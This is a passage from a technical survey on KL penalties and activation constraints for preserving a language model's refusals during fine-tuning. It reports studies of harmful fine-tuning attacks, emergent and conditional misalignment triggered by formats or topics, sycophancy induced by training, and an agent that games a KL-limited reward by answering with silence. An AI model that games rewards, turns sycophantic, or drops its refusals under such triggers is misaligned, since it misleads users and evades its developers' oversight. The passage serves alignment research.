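where the constant c makes the probabilities sum to 1. Under the flawed reward from before, at β = 0.5 the model would answer 51% of the time, compared with 7% under reverse KL. At β = 0.1 the order flips, with 90% under forward KL and 99.6% under reverse. Forward KL grows without limit as refusals disappear, so it always preserves some of them, but it does less to stop answers from becoming common in the first place. For keeping harmful answers rare, reverse KL with a reasonably large β looks like the better choice.

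### A correct estimate with a wrong gradient

Trainers commonly use one of three sampled estimates of reverse KL. With ρ = π_ref(y)/π(y) for a response that the current model writes, they are

k1 = −ln ρ

k2 = ½ (ln ρ)²

k3 = ρ − 1 − ln ρ

The first is the log-ratio already described, which is unbiased but noisy and can be negative for a single sample. The second is biased, although its error is small when the models are close. The third, k3, adds ρ − 1 to the log-ratio. This term averages to zero, so k3 is also unbiased. It is never negative and is usually less noisy than the first.

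Training, however, uses the gradient of the penalty, not its value. The average of an estimate depends on the weights in two ways, through the formula and through the responses that the model is likely to write. When a trainer adds the estimate to the loss and lets software differentiate it, the software follows only the first. For a model whose refusal rate has fallen from 99% to 90%, the averages come out as follows, with gradients taken with respect to the log-odds of answering:

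| | Average value | Average gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Exact reverse KL | 0.144 | 0.216 |
| k1 | 0.144 | 0 |
| k2 | 0.269 | 0.216 |
| k3 | 0.144 | 0.090 |

So k1 has the right value, but its gradient is only noise and gives no regularization. k2 is biased but has exactly the right gradient. k3 has the gradient of forward KL (which Tang and Munos call "reverse"), so a developer who uses it this way minimizes a different objective from the one intended. Tang and Munos found such errors in open-source training libraries and in the published pseudocode for GRPO, a popular reinforcement-learning algorithm.

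How much this matters depends on how far the model is from the reference. When Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics, k3 reached about the same reward at a given KL as the correct gradient did. They suspect this is because the model stayed close to the reference, where the two gradients nearly agree. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one. These two models start much further apart, and k3 did little to reduce the reverse KL between them. If this carries over to repeated updates, the error would be worst once the model has drifted far from the reference, when the penalty is most needed.

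One remedy is to subtract k1 from the reward instead of adding it to the loss. Training then makes responses with a high k1 less likely, which gives the correct gradient. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) compared the options by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics. Adding k1 to the loss often made training unstable. Adding k3 to the loss was stable, but subtracting k1 from the reward gave better models. At β = 0.05, the relative gain in accuracy averaged 6% on mathematics and 19% on college science questions for Qwen, and 16% and 4% for Llama. The experiments did not measure refusals.

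The fourth combination, k3 in the reward, made training collapse partly or completely at every β tested. The refusal example suggests why. If the reference refuses 99% of the time and the current model only 1%, a sampled refusal has ρ = 99 and k3 = 93.4, while a harmful answer has k3 = 3.6. The trainer subtracts k3 from the reward, so the penalty lowers the refusal's reward far more and pushes the model further from the reference by making refusals even rarer.

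Even when the gradient at each token is correct, adding up token-level gradients ignores the effect of an early token on later ones. If opening a response with "Sure" leads to text on which the models disagree strongly, the full gradient makes "Sure" less likely for that reason too, but the token-level version does not. In the imitation experiment, Tang and Munos reduced KL faster with the full gradient.

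The other error arises when the samples come from another model, such as an older checkpoint. Tang, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm*, show in a small example that the usual method then fails to reach the tilted optimum. At this optimum, r(y) − β · ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) is the same for every response, so they minimize its variance. This leads to the right solution whichever model generated the samples, provided the samples cover the same responses as the reference.

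### Stronger penalties on the first few tokens

Refusals depend heavily on how a response begins. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that Llama-2-7B-Chat began its responses to 96% of harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The version without safety training gave harmful responses 68.6% of the time, but only 2.1% when forced to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". On harmful text, the two versions differed mostly in their probabilities for the first few tokens.

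This is a problem for a penalty that treats all tokens alike. After the opening of a harmful training response, an aligned reference predicts much the same continuation as an unaligned model would, so staying close to it there does little for safety. Qi and colleagues instead made the strength of the constraint depend on the position t:

L(θ) = −Σ (2/β_t) · ln σ( β_t · ln( π_θ(y_t) / π_ref(y_t) ) )

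Here σ is the logistic function, and each probability is conditional on the prompt and the preceding tokens. The effect is easier to see in the gradient, which is the ordinary fine-tuning gradient for each token multiplied by

w_t = 2 / ( 1 + (π_θ(y_t) / π_ref(y_t))^β_t )

The weight starts at 1. When training has tripled a token's probability, the weight is 0.2 if β_t is 2 and 0.94 if β_t is 0.1. The method slows further movement but, unlike an added KL penalty, never pulls the model back. Even so, Qi and colleagues also derive it from a KL-regularized objective.

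They set β_t to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. The table compares this with uniform settings on Llama-2-7B-Chat. The two columns come from separate training runs, one on 100 harmful examples and one on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. Before this training, the model had an attack success rate of 1.5% and 25.5% accuracy on GSM8K.

| Training | Attack success after harmful examples | Accuracy after maths training |
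|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 88.9% | 41.7% |
| β = 0.1 throughout | 86.2% | 39.4% |
| β = 0.5 throughout | 7.2% | 34.8% |
| β = 2 throughout | 0.5% | 2.1% |
| Stronger on the first five tokens | 4.6% | 37.4% |

The position-dependent version is better than β = 0.5 throughout on both measures, though not by a huge margin.

Part of the improvement comes from warming up the learning rate. Because the weights all start at 1, the first steps are unconstrained, so Qi and colleagues raised the learning rate gradually over the first ten. The objective clearly mattered when fine-tuning on harmful examples, where attack success was 89.4% with the warm-up alone, 29.1% with the objective alone and 4.6% with both. On harmless dialogue summaries, the warm-up accounted for nearly all of the reduction: attack success was 23.4% with ordinary fine-tuning, 3.8% with the warm-up alone, 23.1% with the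 objective alone and 3.2% with both.

Keeping the opening of a response close to the reference model also preserves that model's weaknesses. When Qi and colleagues supplied the first ten tokens of a harmful response, the original Llama model produced harmful output 51.5% of the time, and staying close to that model would not fix this. The constraint also does little to prevent changes later in a response, such as bad advice in the fourth paragraph.

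In *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) select tokens by identity instead of position. They compared an aligned model with its unaligned version on harmful questions and picked the 50 tokens whose probability alignment had raised most, including "I", "cannot" and "but". Raising the scores of these tokens in the unaligned model cut attack success from 33.5% to 0.5%, while raising the scores of random tokens did not help. Their penalty is a forward KL over only these 50 tokens at every position, with more weight on those that alignment had raised most.

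To handle harmful training text, they also run the reference model a second time without the prompt, so that it sees only the earlier part of the response, and mix the two predictions. Across four models, with up to 10% of the training data harmful, attack success was 6% to 9% on one set of harmful requests and 14% to 30% on another. Task accuracy was close to that of ordinary fine-tuning.

The penalty may miss some changes, though. The trainer rescales the reference's probabilities over the 50 tokens to sum to 1. If it also rescales the current model's probabilities this way, an update that makes all 50 tokens ten times less likely leaves the penalty unchanged, even though the model would then use its refusal words far less.

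### Matching internal activations

Learning without Forgetting is an older continual-learning method that trains a model to reproduce its earlier predictions on the new task's data. Alssum and colleagues adapt it to match the last hidden state h instead:

L(θ) = L_CE(θ) + β · E‖h_θ(x) − h_ref(x)‖²

E averages over the user's data, so the method needs no stored safety examples. The output layer turns h into a score for each token, so an identical h guarantees identical predictions only if that layer is frozen. If training can also change it, the predictions can shift without changing the penalty.

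Unlike KL, squared distance does not depend on how much a change affects the probabilities. Suppose one coordinate of h is the log-odds of refusing. A fall in the refusal rate from 99% to 90% moves this coordinate by 2.40, and a rise to 99.9% moves it by 2.31. The hidden-state penalty is therefore nearly the same for both, at 5.8 and 5.3, whereas reverse KL is 0.144 nats for the first and 0.007 for the second. A hidden-state penalty resists changes to very confident refusals, where KL is weak, but much of the penalty falls on changes that hardly affect the model's output.

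LDIFS, which stands for L2 distance in feature space, extends the comparison to features, or internal activations, in earlier layers. The version that Kaczér and colleagues use for language models penalizes the squared distance between the trained model's activations and the original model's at every token position in every fifth layer. This constrains both the model's output and how the model computes it. It also penalizes harmless reorganization inside the network, and layers with large activations probably dominate the sum.

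The original experiments used image models. *Fine-tuning can cripple your foundation model; preserving features may be the solution* (2023) reports that LDIFS kept features closer to the original model's than any other method tested, although the weights moved further than under L2-SP. The penalty used only satellite images from the new task, but features for everyday objects and traffic signs also stayed close to the original. The experiments did not test whether a penalty on ordinary prompts protects refusals in the same way.

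RefusalGuard narrows the penalty to activations associated with refusal. Asif and Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, first identify a small set of directions in the aligned model's hidden states that influence whether it refuses. They freeze the model's weights and train small modules that edit the hidden states at selected layers. The penalty is

λ · ‖P(h̃ − h)‖²

where h and h̃ are the hidden state before and after the edit, and P keeps only the part along the refusal directions. If refusal corresponds to the first of two coordinates, an edit of (0.3, 4) has a squared length of 0.09 after this projection and 16.09 without it. The model remains free to learn in the other direction.

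They tested this by training on ten harmful examples. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, attack success on AdvBench, a set of harmful instructions, was 70.5% after LoRA training and 0.9% with RefusalGuard. It was 23.0% with Circuit Breaker and 12.0% with RepBend, two existing defences that also work on activations. Editing hidden states without the penalty also weakened refusals quickly, so the penalty seems to matter. With RefusalGuard, accuracy on GSM8K was 67.0%, compared with 76.0% after LoRA training.

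RefusalGuard's safety results are hard to reconcile with its harmfulness ratings. On AdvBench, its Llama model refused 99% of requests, yet 21% of its responses were rated at or near the maximum for harmfulness. On DirectHarm4, a second set of requests, the model refused 98%, yet 33% of its responses were rated that high. At least one of these measures must be misclassifying many responses, so the near-zero attack success rates need checking before anyone relies on them.

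The penalty also compares each edited hidden state with the state just before that edit, not with the state the aligned model would have had at that layer. An edit at an early layer can avoid the refusal directions there and still change them at later layers, which mix the directions together. The penalty at a later layer would not capture this change, because it is already present in the h used for comparison.

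## Which prompts the KL penalty is measured on

A KL penalty directly limits changes in behaviour only on the prompts where the developer measures it. These can be the new task's prompts, a broad sample of text, or prompts chosen because they bear on alignment.

### The new task's prompts

Kaczér et al. and Riemer et al. both measure the KL penalty on the new task's prompts. This requires no extra data, but it doesn't capture changes in how the model responds to harmful requests unless the task's prompts include such requests. The penalty also works against the update, because the developer wants the model's answers to these prompts to change.

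An experiment by Bansal and Sanghavi (2025) illustrates the conflict. In *Context-Free Synthetic Data Mitigates Forgetting*, they fine-tuned OLMo-1B, a small pretrained model, on maths problems with worked solutions, and for each problem added the original model's own answer as a second training example. Training on text that the reference wrote applies a forward KL penalty without keeping the reference in memory. This works because the only part of forward KL that depends on the weights being trained is the average of −log p_θ over the reference's outputs, which is the usual training loss on that text. The original model could solve only 1.6% of GSM8K problems, so its answers, which made up half of the training examples, were mostly wrong. Accuracy reached 19.7%, compared with 29.5% for ordinary fine-tuning.

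### Broad text

Bansal and Sanghavi got better results by having the original model generate text from a prompt containing only the start-of-text token. If those samples are representative of everything the model might write, the training loss on them estimates the forward KL over all text.

| Added to the maths training | Average on older tasks | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| (Original model, no training) | 29.5% | 1.6% |
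| Nothing | 23.6% | 29.5% |
| Original model's answers to the maths problems | 25.1% | 19.7% |
| Some of the original pretraining data | 24.7% | 15.1% |
| Text written from an empty prompt | 28.2% | 29.3% |
| L2 penalty on weight changes | 27.3% | 28.4% |

The empty-prompt row gives the best result from four amounts of added text. With as much added text as maths data, the figures were 27.4% and 26.0%, which still beat the other two kinds of added text but don't clearly beat the weight penalty. Surprisingly, the model's own text worked better than real pretraining data, which Bansal and Sanghavi suspect is too noisy.

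They measured capabilities after one round of fine-tuning, and there is reason to doubt that the method would protect refusals equally well. If one sampled text in 10,000 contains a harmful request followed by a refusal, 40,000 samples will contain about four. A chat model may not write a conversation at all when it generates text without a prompt. One of their samples, from a reasoning model, began with a remark about the imprint on a copy of a book.

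### Alignment prompts

Measuring the penalty on harmful requests and similar prompts deals with this directly, but the original alignment data is often unavailable. *GR-SAP* (Fang, Zhou and Chen, 2026) has the aligned model write safety-related prompts and answer them, then mixes these examples into the new training data at a ratio of one to nine. By the argument above, this is roughly a forward KL penalty of strength 1/9 on the synthetic prompts.

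They split the mismatch between the original alignment data and the synthetic data into two parts:

KL(original‖synthetic) = KL(D‖D̂) + E[ KL(μ(·|x) ‖ p_ref(·|x)) ]

D and D̂ are the distributions of original and synthetic prompts, and μ is the distribution of original responses to a prompt x. The second term is small if alignment training worked. The first term is infinite if the original data contains a kind of prompt that the model never generates. Fang and colleagues judge the first term to be small because the synthetic prompts are similar in meaning to the original ones, but the average similarity could be high even if a topic is missing. Only one of their four models, OLMo 2, has public alignment data to compare the synthetic prompts with.

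The table shows the share of responses that a moderation model flagged as harmful, averaged across five harmless fine-tuning tasks. Aegis and BeaverTails are public safety datasets.

| Safety data added | OLMo 2 | Llama 3 | Qwen2.5 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 6.3% | 16.4% | 45.5% |
| Aegis | 2.5% | 3.6% | 11.8% | 12.8% |
| BeaverTails | 14.0% | 31.6% | 42.2% | 43.4% |
| Original alignment data | 0.6% | – | – | – |
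| Model's own prompts and answers | 0.5% | 0.6% | 10.7% | 13.7% |

For three of the four models, adding BeaverTails was much worse than adding nothing. Adding the models' own data lowered task accuracy by less than a point in most cases, although Mistral's score on one pronoun-resolution task fell from 82.4% to 73.1%.

The method's one departure from a pure KL penalty is that Fang and colleagues replaced the unsafe answers the aligned models gave to some of their own prompts with safe ones, whereas a pure penalty would have preserved the unsafe answers. Llama 3, for example, had agreed to describe a murder in vivid detail for a crime novel.

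A fixed set of alignment prompts also saves computation, because the reference model only has to run on them once. *Safety Anchor* (2026) stores the aligned model's final hidden states on a set of high-risk prompts, then penalizes the squared distance between those and the updated model's hidden states during training.

### Selective Generalization

In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues (2025) make the most direct comparison between a KL penalty on alignment examples and training on those examples. They tested seven ways of using a small alignment set to stop an update from changing behaviour outside the new task. The set was less than a quarter the size of the training data and did not cover all the situations in which bad behaviour appeared. This was deliberate, since real alignment data will have gaps too.

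The first experiment trained Qwen3-8B on bad medical advice, which normally causes emergent misalignment. The aim was for the model to learn the bad advice but stay aligned on everything else, as a stand-in for behaviour that is useful in one setting and dangerous in others. A judge model scored answers from 0 to 100, and scores below 80 counted as misaligned because the original model never scored that low. The alignment set had about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversation.

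Mixing these examples into the training data slightly reduced alignment on general questions. Giving them more weight improved alignment, but the model learned less of the medical behaviour. A reverse KL penalty on the same examples gave a better trade-off, and so did DPO, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. Longer training with the KL penalty improved the trade-off further, but none of the methods removed it. Azarbal and colleagues also mention an independent experiment with the same medical data in which a KL penalty worked better than mixing.

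A commenter on the post asked why the gap was so large, since a KL penalty should amount to adding more alignment data. That is true of forward KL if the reference model wrote the responses, but the authors replied that these responses came from elsewhere. Ordinary training on them teaches the model to imitate that dataset, while a KL penalty on the same text trains it to stay consistent with the reference. Some of the responses were also not very good, since they came from a dataset of paired answers, in which the preferred answer may only be better than a bad alternative.

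This explanation seems largely right, but the authors had not yet repeated the experiment with responses from the reference model. Fang and colleagues' results also suggest it, since the models' own answers protected them and BeaverTails mostly did harm, although the prompts differed there too. The KL penalty also gets more information from each example, because ordinary training uses only the token that appears at each position.

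The second experiment trained Gemma-2b on problems about greatest common divisors. In some problems, the user proposed an answer and asked for confirmation, and the proposed answer was always correct. Training improved the model's maths, including modular arithmetic, which was not in the data. It also made the model sycophantic: it confirmed users' wrong answers even when it answered the same question correctly without a proposed answer. The effect was strongest in maths but extended to questions about capital cities and medical advice.

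The alignment examples here were corrections of false claims about capital cities. A KL penalty on these examples and matching internal activations both looked promising. Gradient projection, which removes the part of each task update that lies along the gradient of the alignment data, did best, but the error bars across six runs were wide, so the ranking is uncertain.

Among the alignment examples, only those about greatest common divisors reduced sycophancy about greatest common divisors. Azarbal and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a toy problem, where a model learned to assign colours to points by a rule that depended on a trigger word. When they then reversed the rule for words for positive emotions, accuracy on all other categories of trigger words fell to zero. Adding examples with one word from another category usually restored little accuracy beyond that word. Using five words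 from a category restored more, and for some categories the benefit spread to others. Words for negative emotions, the closest in meaning to the changed category, were the hardest to protect.

The toy problem used mixing, so it doesn't establish that a KL penalty would be equally narrow. Still, a developer should not expect a few hundred prompts on one topic to protect the rest of the model's behaviour.

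### What a small average permits

Even with a broad set of prompts, a large change on a few of them can add little to the penalty, because the penalty is an average. Suppose an update changes the model on only one prompt out of 1,000, where it now always gives a response that had a probability of 0.001 under the reference model. The reverse KL on that prompt is ln(1/0.001) = 6.9 nats, but the average rises by only 0.007. A fall in the refusal rate from 99% to 97.6% on every prompt would raise the average by about as much.

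Forward KL is no better here. If the model gives the new response 99% of the time, forward KL is 4.6 nats on that prompt but 0.005 nats averaged over all prompts. When a kind of prompt makes up one in 1,000, a random set of 300 has a 74% chance of containing none, so the developer may see no change at all.

Fine-tuning can change a model's behavior much more on some prompts than on others. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and harmless conversations. GPT-4.1 had written the responses in those conversations, so training GPT-4.1 on them acts approximately like a forward KL penalty on ordinary prompts. With up to 90% insecure code in the mixture, at most 2.1% of GPT-4.1's answers to standard test questions were misaligned. With a system prompt instruction to answer as a Python string, the rate was 31.2%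 for the mixture with 20% insecure code and 43.3% for the one with 90%.

They also trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, and its score on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, did not fall. But when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, instead of the standard question's "road trip", 8.7% of the answers were misaligned.

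A question about a fishing trip is not a recipe request and is unlikely to be in a standard alignment set. A developer could reword some alignment prompts to share the new data's format, topic or vocabulary and measure the penalty on those too, but this helps only with features the developer thinks of.

### Limits on each prompt

Limiting the KL on each prompt separately would fix the averaging problem. With a limit of 0.1 nats per prompt, the probability of the response in the example could not rise above about 4%, whereas an average limit of 0.007 nats lets it rise to 100%.

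*Every Sample Counts* (Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro, 2026) develops a way to train with such limits. Each training example has its own penalty strength, whereas an ordinary penalty applies one strength to all examples. An example's penalty strength increases for as long as the example violates its limit, so easy examples soon have little influence while the penalty on hard ones keeps growing.

Their safety experiment limits refusal probabilities rather than KL. They started from a 7-billion-parameter Llama model that was helpful but unsafe, and kept the KL from it as low as possible while requiring a minimum probability of refusal on every harmful prompt and a maximum on every harmless one. Over the worst 5% of test prompts, the average violation was 0.09, compared with 0.31 under a limit on the average and 0.32 under a fixed penalty. The model also stayed closer to its starting point on harmless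 requests, with an average KL of 0.19, compared with 0.38 under the limit on the average and 1.9 under the fixed penalty.

In another experiment, on ranking search results, Hounie and colleagues tried both a tighter average limit and a larger fixed penalty, but the largest violations remained.

Adapting this to a KL penalty would take some care, because a strict limit would stop an update from completely changing a response when it should, for instance when a fact has changed. Hounie and colleagues let individual limits relax, with a penalty for doing so, which would help. A larger restriction is that the limits apply only to prompts in the training set. They carried over well to similar test prompts but are not guaranteed to hold on new kinds of prompts.

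### When the reference imitates trusted behaviour

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that a KL limit can fail even if it covers every possible situation. They consider an agent that maximizes an imperfect reward while staying close, in reverse KL, to a model that imitates trusted humans. Their limit applies to the largest KL over everything the agent might observe, so the weakness is in the reference model rather than in which situations the limit covers.

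Suppose the humans would never take some action, but the imitator is unsure and gives it a probability of 1%. The imitator is still a good model of the humans, since KL(humans‖imitator) is only 0.01 nats. An agent that takes the action 1% of the time, as the imitator does, has zero KL divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the humans. An agent that always takes the action has a divergence of only 4.6 nats from the imitator.

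Their main theorem assumes an idealized imitator that considers every computable predictor of human behaviour. It gives each predictor a prior weight of 2^−ℓ, where ℓ is the length of its program in bits, and updates the weights on the data. For any predictor that fits the human data, there is another that copies it until some event that has never happened before, then maximizes the reward. If the second program is Δ bits longer, its weight is at least 2^−Δ times the first one's. The two make identical predictions until the event occurs, so no amount of human data can change that ratio.

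After the event, the imitator therefore assigns reward-maximizing behaviour a probability of at least 2^−Δ, and an agent can adopt that behaviour with a total KL divergence of about Δ · ln 2 nats. If Δ is 100, the total is 69 nats over the rest of the agent's existence, or 0.00007 nats per action if it takes a million actions.

The result is meaningful only if the reward function and the new event both have short descriptions. Cohen and colleagues prove that simple new events run out extremely slowly as experience accumulates. They also assume that near-maximal reward is harmful and that the agent can find strategies that achieve it. They acknowledge that the argument's main limitation is that no real language model is an idealized imitator of this kind.

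To see whether anything similar happens in practice, they trained an agent on top of Mixtral, a language model trained only to predict text. The agent wrote a teacher's lines in a conversation, an unmodified Mixtral wrote the student's, and the reward was how positive the student sounded. With a KL budget of 20 nats for the whole conversation, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, which the sentiment classifier scored as neutral. Most of the KL came from the first few silences. After those, the unmodified Mixtral also gave a high probability to further silence, so continuing it added almost no KL. With 10 nats, the agent did the same less consistently.

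A reference model can follow a policy 10 nats away in about one in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would keep answering with silence, so the agent was probably further from real teachers than from Mixtral. The share of empty replies was at least as large in longer conversations with the same total KL budget, so a low KL per token is not very reassuring. The experiment did not test whether reward-maximizing strategies are simple, because silence is simple for other reasons.

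An aligned reference model is in a somewhat better position than Cohen and colleagues' imitator, because its developers have tested it. But they cannot determine through ordinary testing whether the model gives a dangerous response with a probability of one in a million or one in a billion. Switching to that response would incur a KL penalty of 13.8 nats in the first case and 20.7 in the second, and a strong enough reward could outweigh either.

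Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious reference, which keeps a set of plausible predictors and assigns each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. If one predictor gives two actions 60% and 40%, and another gives them 90% and 10%, the reference uses 60% and 10%, and asks a human for help the remaining 30% of the time. As long as the set includes the true model of the humans, staying within a given KL of this reference guarantees staying within the same KL of the humans. Nobody knows how to compute this reference for a real language model. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an ensemble of models might be a step toward it, but hesitate to recommend one where catastrophe is possible.

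In a LessWrong thread about the paper *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, one commenter objected that the plan would stop working once someone wanted an AI to do what the imitated person could not. For example, people can recognize a cure for malaria as good even if it involves steps they would never have taken. Another commenter replied that where past rewards are a good guide to future ones, past behaviour probably is too. Cohen and colleagues accept part of the objection, since they expect their method to give up some of what a superhuman system could achieve.

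The second commenter also compared the silent teacher to adversarial examples, small changes to an image that make a classifier fail. By analogy, a penalty could check whether the output looks normal at several scales, from single tokens up to a summary of the whole conversation. A summary in which the teacher ignored every message would look much stranger than any one blank line, but a penalty on summaries is untested in training.

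## Staying close by training on the model's own outputs

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on text written by others, such as human experts or a stronger model. In on-policy training, the model writes its own responses and the trainer scores or corrects them. Several studies have found that on-policy training keeps a model closer to where it started, even without a penalty for drifting, although newer experiments suggest that part of the difference comes from how people tune the supervised runs.

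### Reweighting what the model already does

Suppose a model solves a maths problem by algebra 30% of the time and by trial and error 10% of the time, and otherwise gets it wrong. If the trainer keeps only the model's correct responses, the new target is 75% algebra and 25% trial and error, which preserves the original 3:1 ratio. The target's reverse KL from the original model is ln(1/0.4) = 0.92 nats. A textbook that solves everything by trial and error gives a target that is just as accurate but 2.30 nats away. If the textbook uses a method that the model tries once in 1,000 attempts, the distance is 6.9 nats.

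The filtered target is always the closest, as Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) show in *RL's Razor*. Let p be the original model's distribution over responses, S the set of correct ones, and q any distribution that contains only correct responses. Then

KL(q‖p) = KL(q‖p(·|S)) − ln p(S)

where p(·|S) is the original distribution rescaled over the correct responses. The last term does not depend on q, and the first is zero only if q equals p(·|S). Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Denser ≠ Better*, prove that the same kind of reweighting also minimizes forward KL for any given success rate below 100%.

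Reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for correct responses and 0 for wrong ones takes a small step toward this target, then samples again from the updated model. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal prove that repeating this leads to the always-correct policy with the smallest reverse KL from the starting model. Their proof assumes that the policies the model can represent form an exponential family, which is generally untrue of neural networks, so the theorem explains a tendency but doesn't guarantee the result for a real model.

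### What predicts forgetting in *RL's Razor*

They tested this on Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct with maths problems, chemistry questions and a task of choosing the right software tool for a request. They also trained a 7-billion-parameter robot-control model to pick up a can. For the language models, they used GRPO without a KL term. GRPO samples a group of responses to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. In the supervised runs, DeepSeek R1 wrote the maths solutions and GPT-4o wrote the chemistry answers.

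They trained dozens of models with each method and compared the best trade-offs between new and old tasks. As accuracy on the new task rose, scores on older benchmarks stayed almost level with reinforcement learning but fell with supervised training. The fall was sharpest in maths, where even small gains on the new task came with large drops on the older benchmarks.

To find out what drives forgetting, they used a network small enough to train hundreds of times. They first trained it to classify both handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They then fine-tuned it to tell odd digits from even ones, counting any label of the right parity as correct, and measured how much worse it became at classifying clothing. For several measures of change, the table shows how much of the variation in forgetting a quadratic curve explained (R²).

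| Change from the original network | R² |
|---|---|
| Forward KL on the new task | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL on the new task | 0.93 |
| Fisher-weighted squared weight change | 0.58 |
| Squared change in hidden activations | 0.55 |
| Absolute weight change | 0.34 |

EWC penalizes the Fisher-weighted distance, and they computed it on the old task's inputs, so 0.58 is surprisingly low. One possible reason is that many runs moved too far for the quadratic approximation to hold. In the language models, forward KL on the new task gave an R² of 0.71. They attribute the weaker fit to noise in the estimates of KL and accuracy.

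A correlation across runs could have some other cause, so they also built an ideal supervised dataset. For each digit, they chose labels that always had the right parity and otherwise stayed as close as possible to the original network's predictions. Supervised training on these labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. Training on labels from a network already trained with reinforcement learning gave about the same trade-off as reinforcement learning. In this small setting, at least, the target distribution mattered more than the algorithm.

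It is still odd that KL on the new task's prompts predicts losses on unrelated tasks, since a penalty on those prompts doesn't directly constrain behaviour elsewhere. An update that changes the model a lot on one task probably tends to change it a lot on others too. KL would then be a useful warning sign, but keeping it low on the new task wouldn't necessarily protect everything else. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal acknowledge that they can't explain the mechanism.

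### Weaker correlations in *Retaining by Doing*

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, ran a similar comparison on Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with one to eight billion parameters. The supervised training used correct answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, in percentage points, where a negative drop is an improvement:

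| New task | Supervised: gain | Supervised: drop on other tasks | GRPO: gain | GRPO: drop on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| General knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |

GRPO here included a KL penalty with β = 0.05. Removing it hardly changed the trade-off between gains and drops, except for Llama models trained to follow instructions. The penalty therefore explains little of GRPO's advantage in most of these experiments.

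They also found a correlation of 0.52 between forward KL from the initial model and the drop on other tasks, which corresponds to an R² of about 0.27 for a straight line. GRPO had the lowest KL and the smallest drops, but the pattern was less clear among the supervised runs. When they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on general knowledge, answers from the large Llama model produced a KL of 9.2 and a drop of 11.9 points, while Qwen's own answers produced a lower KL of 3.0 but a larger drop of 14.0 points. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) reports another exception, in which a model trained by reinforcement learning retained more than a supervised one despite a larger KL.

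Training on Qwen's own answers caused severe forgetting, which is hard to reconcile with the theory because correct answers sampled from the initial model are samples from p(·|S), the closest possible target. The dataset contained at most five answers per prompt and training passed over them twice, so the model may have learned those particular texts instead of the distribution they came from. Sampling fresh answers at the start of each pass mostly prevented the forgetting. So the answers don't have to come from the latest version of the model, but a single batch from the initial model was not enough.

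*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) gives a theoretical argument that treats the old and new behaviour as two modes of one distribution. If the training data contains only the new behaviour, the best supervised fit gives the old mode zero weight, while minimizing reverse KL toward a target with both modes leaves the old one almost untouched. But only the reverse-KL target includes the old behaviour, so the argument doesn't isolate the effect of on-policy sampling. In simulations by Chen and colleagues, reverse KL also led to forgetting when the new behaviour was far from anything the model already did.

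### Learning rates and harder tasks

Supervised training may have looked worse in these comparisons because of the learning rates and batch sizes used. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) retrained the models from several of them with lower learning rates and smaller batches. On the tool task, this lowered accuracy on the new task by 1.03 points but preserved 9.27 points more on older tasks. The worst supervised result in *Retaining by Doing* came from training Llama-3.1-8B on general knowledge. For that case, they found a setting that matched GRPO's gain with essentially no loss on other tasks.

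Chen and colleagues had tried a lower learning rate themselves and found that it reduced forgetting but fell short on the new task, so finding a good setting evidently takes some searching. *RL's Razor* is less open to this criticism because it compared whole trade-off curves, although none of its supervised language-model runs used a learning rate below 0.00001. It now seems unlikely that supervised training inevitably causes forgetting, so the better argument for on-policy training is that it is harder to get badly wrong.

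Reinforcement learning can forget as well. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, trained vision-language models on five recent tasks in a row, including navigation, geometry and financial charts. Earlier skills declined substantially. GRPO's usual KL term did not prevent this and made the new tasks harder to learn. They put this down to measuring KL on the current task's prompts. For the old task's prompts, they prove that

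|change in average reward| ≤ B · √(K/2)

where B is the range of the reward and K is the forward KL over whole responses, measured from the model before the update. If the reward is 1 for a refusal and 0 for an answer, a K of 0.02 nats on harmful requests guarantees that the refusal rate changes by no more than ten points. For the earlier example of a fall from 99% to 90%, K is 0.071 and the bound allows a change of 19 points, so it is fairly loose.

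### Self-distillation

Reinforcement learning needs a reward, but developers often have only examples of good responses. Self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), from Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, turns such examples into on-policy training. It relies on the fact that a model often performs a task much better after reading a worked example. For each prompt x with a demonstration c:

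1. The student, which is the model given only x, writes a response.
2. The teacher, which is a copy of the model given both x and c, assigns next-token probabilities at every position in the student's response.
3. The trainer adds up the KL divergences between the student's and the teacher's probabilities.
4. The trainer updates the student to reduce this sum, holding the teacher constant, and then moves the teacher's weights slightly toward the student's.

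With student weights θ and teacher weights φ, the loss is

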